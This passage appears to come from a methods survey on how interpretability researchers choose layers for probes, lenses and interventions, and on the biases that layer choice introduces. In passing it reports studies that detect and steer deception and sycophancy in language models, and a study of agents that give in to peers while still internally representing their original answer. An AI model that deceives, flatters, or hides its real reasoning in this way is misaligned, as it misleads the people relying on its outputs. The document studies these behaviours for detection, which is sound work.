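If one method is tried at more layers than another, its best score will tend to be higher even when the two are equally good, and the formula for selection optimism gives the size of the advantage. Suppose two kinds of probe are both 80% accurate at every layer, and a researcher reports each one's best layer on 200 test items. If the errors at different layers are unrelated, a probe tried at 32 layers will score about 2.6 percentage points higher on average than one tried at five.

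*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) handles the same problem for random seeds, the numbers that set the starting point of training. The researchers train each type of probe with 100 seeds, select the seed with the lowest validation loss, and compare the selected probes by test loss. They then resample the seeds to estimate how often one type would beat another with 100 tries each. The best types beat the linear probes in over 99.9% of cases. The same design can be used for layers if each method gets the same number of layer and seed combinations.

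Comparing the best of all the middle layers with the output layer is a common form of unequal search, because the middle layers get many chances to score well and the output layer gets only one. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures the effect in models of electrical brain recordings, across 36 combinations of dataset, model and starting weights. Choosing each model's best layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36 combinations, the chosen middle layer beat the output layer when the choice was based on test data, but lost to it when the choice was based on validation data. In one of these, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

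The middle layer kept a real lead in 11 combinations. The largest lead was 0.202, but a copy of that model with random weights had much the same curve, so the lead came from the architecture rather than training. A comparison with the output layer therefore needs a check against a random-weight copy as well as a separate validation set.

Running the same search for every model can also change how the models rank. *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (Fu, Liu and Zhao, 2026) compared five brain-recording models on three tasks. With a plain average of the final layer's vectors, the model REVE had an average rank of 1.67 and CBraMod had 4.00. The researchers then selected, for each model, how to combine the final layer's vectors, and after that which layer to use. They made both choices using development participants and scored the results on other people. REVE's average rank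 became 1.00 and CBraMod's became 2.67.

Changing how the vectors were combined improved the final layer's results in all 15 pairs of model and task, and then changing the layer helped further in 12. Searching the layers first, with plain averaging, would have made some of the final layer's weakness look like an effect of depth when it came from the averaging.

The data used to choose the layer must also favor neither side of the comparison. A layer chosen on prompts about concept A will suit concept A, as the discussion of circular analysis explained, and a layer chosen with one tool can suit that tool. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses layer 17 for all 28 of its relations, partly because lenses work in the middle of the network and partly because layer 17 is most often the best layer for the study's linear relation maps. It is the best layer for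 15 relations, and the best layers for the rest range from 5 to 23. The paper says that using a single layer doesn't establish that the results would hold at another.

### Regions of different sizes

A comparison between two parts of a network can reverse because one of them has more layers. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to models that run the same layers several times. One, Ouro-2.6B, passes its input through a stack of 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid wanted to know whether the middle of the stack holds more nameable concepts than the rest.

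They rebuilt the vector at each layer and position as a weighted sum of J-lens directions. A word counts as present if its direction is among the first 25 chosen and its weight is above a threshold. In the fourth pass, the middle layers held 22.3 of these entries per layer and the other layers 16.6. But the middle contains only 17 of the 47 layers that the lens covers, so it had fewer entries in total, about 380 compared with about 500 in the other layers.

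The rate per layer is the right measure for a claim that the middle layers are richer. The total would suit a claim about where most of the entries are, although it would reflect the researchers' choice of boundary more than the model.

Distance from the lens's target can mislead in a similar way. Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times, and a J-lens reads it reliably only within one or two runs of the lens's target. With four lenses aimed at different depths, the number of concepts seemed to rise steadily as the model ran. Most of that rise came from the layers' distance from their lens's target, and it disappeared when Wang and Reid added lenses so that every layer was close to a target. Eleven consecutive runs in the middle then held between 31 and 44 entries each.

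Ordinary models also have this problem, though less severely. In Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens has to account for 11 layers when reading from layer 52 but only one when reading from layer 62. Some of the difference between 0.22 and 0.73 in *Silent Dissent* could therefore come from the lens becoming more accurate rather than the bridge becoming stronger.

Wang and Reid also found a comparison that reverses when the scoring method changes, even with the same layers. They asked Qwen3.6-27B what the largest land animal eats, and counted words related to the answer that the model never wrote, such as "tree". By a simple count of the top eight tokens, these unwritten words were about as common as the written ones in layers 24 to 48 (1,076 entries to 1,116), but only a quarter as common from layer 55 on (56 to 231). By the weighted sums, their share rose between the same layers, from 42 against 326 to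 37 against 112. The researchers attribute the apparent loss of unwritten words in the simple count to competition for the eight places.

### Each method's best layer and a common layer

When two methods or models do best at different depths, comparing each at its own best layer can give a different result from comparing both at the same layers. The first comparison is useful to readers who will tune the layer anyway, and the second to readers who want to know which is better at a given depth. A paper can report the two separately, with the layer numbers for each, and state which one its conclusion is based on. If they disagree, that is a finding about depth and belongs in the results.

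Comparing methods at every common layer is safer than picking one layer. *The Reference Matters* (2026) does this for two methods that predict a network's properties from the weights of a single layer. Over the central 70% of depth, one method won at every layer in three families of models and at 82.7% of layers in the fourth. A win rate like this shows that the result doesn't depend on finding the right layer. It doesn't measure how large the wins were, and the researchers had already excluded both ends of the network because accuracy was low there.

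Sometimes the choice of layer does not matter. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares families of language models, reading each model at its own selected layer. In each model, the scores of the three best candidate layers differ by less than 0.015, and choosing another of the three would change any comparison between families by at most 0.01. A paper can remove doubt about its layer choice by briefly reporting figures like these.

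### How much a perfect choice could add

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained over 54,000 linear probes on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 text classification tasks. They probed the residual stream at every layer and seven places inside each layer, such as the output of the attention component. The best probe was about 70% of the way through each Qwen3 model and about halfway through each Llama 3 and Gemma 3 model.

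They express the value of the choice as a gain over the usual practice of probing the final residual stream:

`best possible gain = max over layers and places of accuracy − accuracy of the final residual stream`

They call this an oracle gain because it comes from using the test scores to pick the winner. It is too high as an estimate of what a user would get, for the reasons that apply to any peak. It is still useful as an upper bound, because no method of choosing among the same probes without the test scores could have beaten it on these tests. The gain averaged 2.9 percentage points across the nine models and never exceeded 4.1.

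Odonnat and colleagues tested a fixed choice, reading the vector at 60% of depth after the second normalization step, just before the multilayer perceptron. It gained 2.4 points on average, or 86% of the bound, so searching every layer and place could have added less than half a point. Reading the residual stream at the same depth gained only about 0.5 points on average and lost 1.1 points in the smallest Llama model. Even the best residual-stream layer, picked with hindsight, gained only 39.3% of the bound. Someone who compared only residual-stream layers would have concluded that depth matters fairly little and missed the larger gain from reading a different place in the same layer.

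The 86% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 60% depth and the normalization step after seeing how the same nine models did on the same tasks. They used one setting for all nine models, so the effect is probably small. The more important limit is that these probes classify a whole text from the average of its token vectors, while the bands in *Silent Dissent* concern one unspoken word at one position. For Qwen3.6-27B, both bands, at 83% to 87% and at 98% of depth, are outside the 50% to 70% range.

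## Checking the chosen layer by intervention

A readout can show that a concept is present at a layer, but not that the model uses it there. To test whether it does, researchers change the layer's activations while the model is running and see whether its output changes. The layers where these changes affect the output most are often not the ones with the clearest readouts.

### Readable in four tasks, used in two

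In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared near the top of the J-lens readouts in all four tasks.

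The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was the same across eight passages. The language could be read from the model about equally well in every task, but the replacement affected only the two tasks that asked about the language or required reasoning from it.

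The layer where a concept is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where the model uses it. A concept can stay readable long after the model has finished using it, and an earlier layer may hold information in a form that later layers can use but a lens can't turn into words. In both cases, a researcher who looks for the clearest readout will choose a layer that is too late.

### Four ways to change an activation

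In patching, a researcher runs two prompts that lead to different answers, takes the vector at one layer from the first run, puts it in the same place in the second, and runs the remaining layers. If the second run's answer switches to that of the first, the vector carried enough information to determine the answer. But the vector also carries everything else the model had computed there, so patching alone doesn't show which concept was responsible.

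Swapping lens coordinates changes much less. Let v_s and v_t be the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let c_s and c_t be the amounts of each in the vector h. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

`new h = h + (c_t − c_s) × (v_s − v_t)`

A researcher can also add a direction, which is usually called steering, or remove one, which is called ablation:

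`adding: new h = h + αv`

`removing: new h = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) × v`

The number α sets the strength of the push.

These interventions can all show that a layer influences the output, but that doesn't quite show how the model normally works. A strong enough intervention may make the model produce its output in a way it never would by itself. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) separate three claims: that a researcher can decode some information from a layer, that changing the layer changes the output, and that the model used that information to reach its own decision. They say their evidence supports the first two but not the third.

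### Swapping the spider before the legs

Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced the unspoken concept "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unspoken intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept on 70% of the questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

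The swap might have produced these results by changing the answer directly, in which case the model might not be using the intermediate step at all. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", since the two often occur together, and the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6".

To test this, researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only through a hidden trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. If the model instead identifies, for example, an animal and then looks up how many legs it has, swapping the animal should work earlier than swapping the number, and stop working once the model has the number. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median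 of about 17% of the model's depth. That is about four of the 25 layers sampled, so the spacing between sampled layers is unlikely to explain the gap.

The timing comparison is good evidence against the hidden-answer explanation as a general account of the successful swaps. It uses only successful trials, so it provides no evidence about the 30% of questions on which the swap failed. The 17% figure is a median, so it can't be used to choose the layer at which to look for the intermediate concept in a particular question.

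A failed swap is hard to interpret. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for facts about them. The swap changed the top answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model does small arithmetic without the swapped directions, or because it represents the numbers in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

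### Naming a concept and avoiding it

A model can also use the same concept differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country or a country that the sentence was not about, and kept 63 items on which the model reliably did both. They then removed the direction for the implied concept from either an early part of the band (layers 38–54) or a late part (layers 75–92).

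Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" regardless of the question. Removing it from the early layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. The early representation seems to help the model keep track of what it must not say, while the late one makes it more likely to say the word.

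The researchers had selected items on which the model almost never failed, so any disturbance might have raised the failure rate. To test this, they made a change of equal size along the direction of another concept from the same category, which raised the failure rate much less.

In this case, the layer at which the model uses the concept of France depends on the task. The early layers matter only for the task other than naming, so testing only naming would have made them seem irrelevant to the concept.

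### Verdicts that change before a lens can read them

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared reading and patching in LLM judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' answers, usually by choosing the better of two. For each judge, they looked for the earliest depth at which a patch reliably flipped the verdict and the earliest depth at which a lens reading matched the judge's final verdict. The median was 0.58 of the model's depth for patching and 0.91 for the lens. The patching depth was earlier in 34 of the 39 judges for which they had both measurements.

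At 0.7 of the depth of one of these judges, the lens would typically show no verdict yet, although changing the activations there could already reverse the final verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers hold the information that determines the verdict in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't yet decode.

The figure of 0.58 marks the earliest depth at which a patch is enough to change the judge's decision. This is different from where the decision forms, which may happen gradually over several layers, according to the paper. The depth also depends on the task. When a judge scored a single answer against a set of criteria instead of comparing two answers, the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth.

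A different intervention could have pointed to different layers. When they added a direction instead of patching, the effect kept growing with depth. Its slope, the change in the verdict for a given increase in strength, was 0.13 at 20% of depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. A researcher who chose the layer with the strongest steering effect would have picked one near the output, where fewer layers remain to absorb or undo the change.

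A probe trained on a judge's activations often agreed with human preferences more than the judge's own verdict did, but the size of that improvement barely predicted how early a patch could flip the verdict (a correlation of 0.06).

### Injecting the bridge in "Silent Dissent"

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou could read the bridges, the unspoken countries and cities behind the agents' original answers, in agents that had given in to their peers. They also tested whether strengthening a bridge would bring the original answer back. They added the bridge's J-lens direction to the activation at one layer of the band, at the position where the agent begins its answer. They tried three layers per model and four strengths, from 0.1 to 0.8 times the length of that activation.

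They then counted how often the most likely next token was the first token of the original answer. These are the results for the two Qwen models at a strength of 0.2, with 95% intervals where they give them:

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 41% (29–54%) | 19% (14–25%) |
| Control bridge | 8% (4–19%) | 9% (5–14%) |
| Random direction | 6% | 5% |

After the same treatment, the original answer came back in at most 4% of cases in Gemma, no more than with the control bridge, and never in Llama. The Gemma result is surprising because the bridge was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B, which responded quite differently.

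Ni and Zou call these tests exploratory. They picked the best strength after seeing the results, which favors the bridge, but probably not by much. If all four strengths had been as ineffective as the control bridge, picking the best would have raised the rate from 8% to about 12% in Qwen3.5-4B and from 9% to about 11% in Qwen3.6-27B. These estimates use the formula for selection optimism and the number of agents implied by the intervals. The effect is therefore fairly secure in the smaller model but less so in the larger one, because there the intervals for the original and control bridges meet at 14%.

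At higher strengths, the bridge's effect disappeared, while random directions restored the original answer more often. A study that tested only high strengths would have found no effect specific to the bridge in any model.

Gemma may use the bridge despite the null result. Ni and Zou point out that pushing along one direction at one position may not capture the way the model uses it. They also injected only at layers from the band they had chosen for reading, which in Gemma begins about three-quarters of the way through the model. Gemma may use the country to look up its capital before then. Qwen3.5-4B's band is about as late, so depth alone can't explain the difference between the models, but trying earlier layers in Gemma would be an obvious next step. The reported rates pool the three layers, so they don't show which layer worked best in the Qwen models.

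### The intervention needs a layer too

Researchers who intervene on a model still have to choose a layer in which to make the change. They often try several places and keep the one that works, as they might with a readout.

To test how the J-lens directions affect a model's reports of experience, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions at each position from layers 38 to 54. The models then described their own processing in more detached, mechanical terms. The researchers stopped at layer 54 to keep the answers coherent, so the later layers remain largely untested. Those layers may contribute just as much to the reports, but changing them tends to damage the model's writing, and the experiment can't separate that damage from their contribution.

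Bajwa and Poesio, who chose their detection layers by probe score, chose separate layers for steering. They added a behavior's direction at each layer in turn and measured how far this moved the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about a transcript, such as whether the assistant was being deceptive. If d is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

`effect = (d after steering − d without the behavior) / (d with the behavior − d without the behavior)`

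An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means steering made a transcript without the behavior look like one with the behavior. The layers kept were the five neighboring ones with the largest total effect.

| Behavior | Layer used for detection | Layers used for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

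The two choices agree only for deception. For sycophancy, the best detection layer is nine layers past the end of the most effective block for steering. Some of the distance may be due to chance in where the peaks fell, since the other behaviors may have plateaus like the one for deception.

The best layers to steer depend on which effect is measured. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers 6 to 10 by how steering affected the model's judgment of a transcript, not its behavior. On new conversations, the strongest steering towards "high-stakes" moved that judgment by 1.34 on the scale above. But when the model wrote its own replies, another model scored them at only 2.38 out of 10 for the behavior, compared with 1.67 without steering. Steering at these layers may therefore work best for changing how the model judges a conversation but poorly for changing what it writes.

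### Controls for the layer of an intervention

The most direct control is to repeat the intervention at every layer and plot the effect at each one. If the study needs a single layer or block, the researcher can choose it on one set of prompts and report the effect on another, as with a probe. Bajwa and Poesio chose their steering layers on training transcripts, so the choice couldn't favor the test sets. The strength of the intervention should be chosen the same way. Ni and Zou could have chosen their strength on the development facts and then run the test facts once.

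The size of the change also has to be comparable between layers. Activations differ in length from layer to layer, so adding the same vector can change the activations greatly at one layer and negligibly at another. Ni and Zou scaled each added vector to the length of the activation. Bajwa and Poesio instead defined one unit of strength as the change that moves the average activation for examples without the behavior to the average for examples with it, which makes their curves easier to compare across layers and behaviors.

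At each layer, a change of the same size along an unrelated direction shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In the experiment on reports of experience, these control changes left the language near its usual level, so disturbance alone didn't cause the shift. But removing the direction being tested also flattened the model's descriptions of other people's feelings, so the effect wasn't specific to the model's own experience.

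A null result needs a positive control. Ni and Zou added the direction of the original answer, which restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases across the four models. This shows that the injection worked in Gemma, but it is an easier test than adding the bridge, because the model has nothing left to look up. Gurnee and colleagues had a more closely matched control. They changed a model's representation of line lengths from the forties to the sixties, and its line breaks did not move. When they asked the model for the length, the same change shifted its answer from 46 to 65.

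A change at one layer may work only because later layers turn it into something else. On 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the part of the intermediate concept's representation that the J-lens directions don't capture, and the answer changed to match the swap on 28% of them. When they repeated the swap while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the effect had passed through the directions the swap was meant to leave unchanged.
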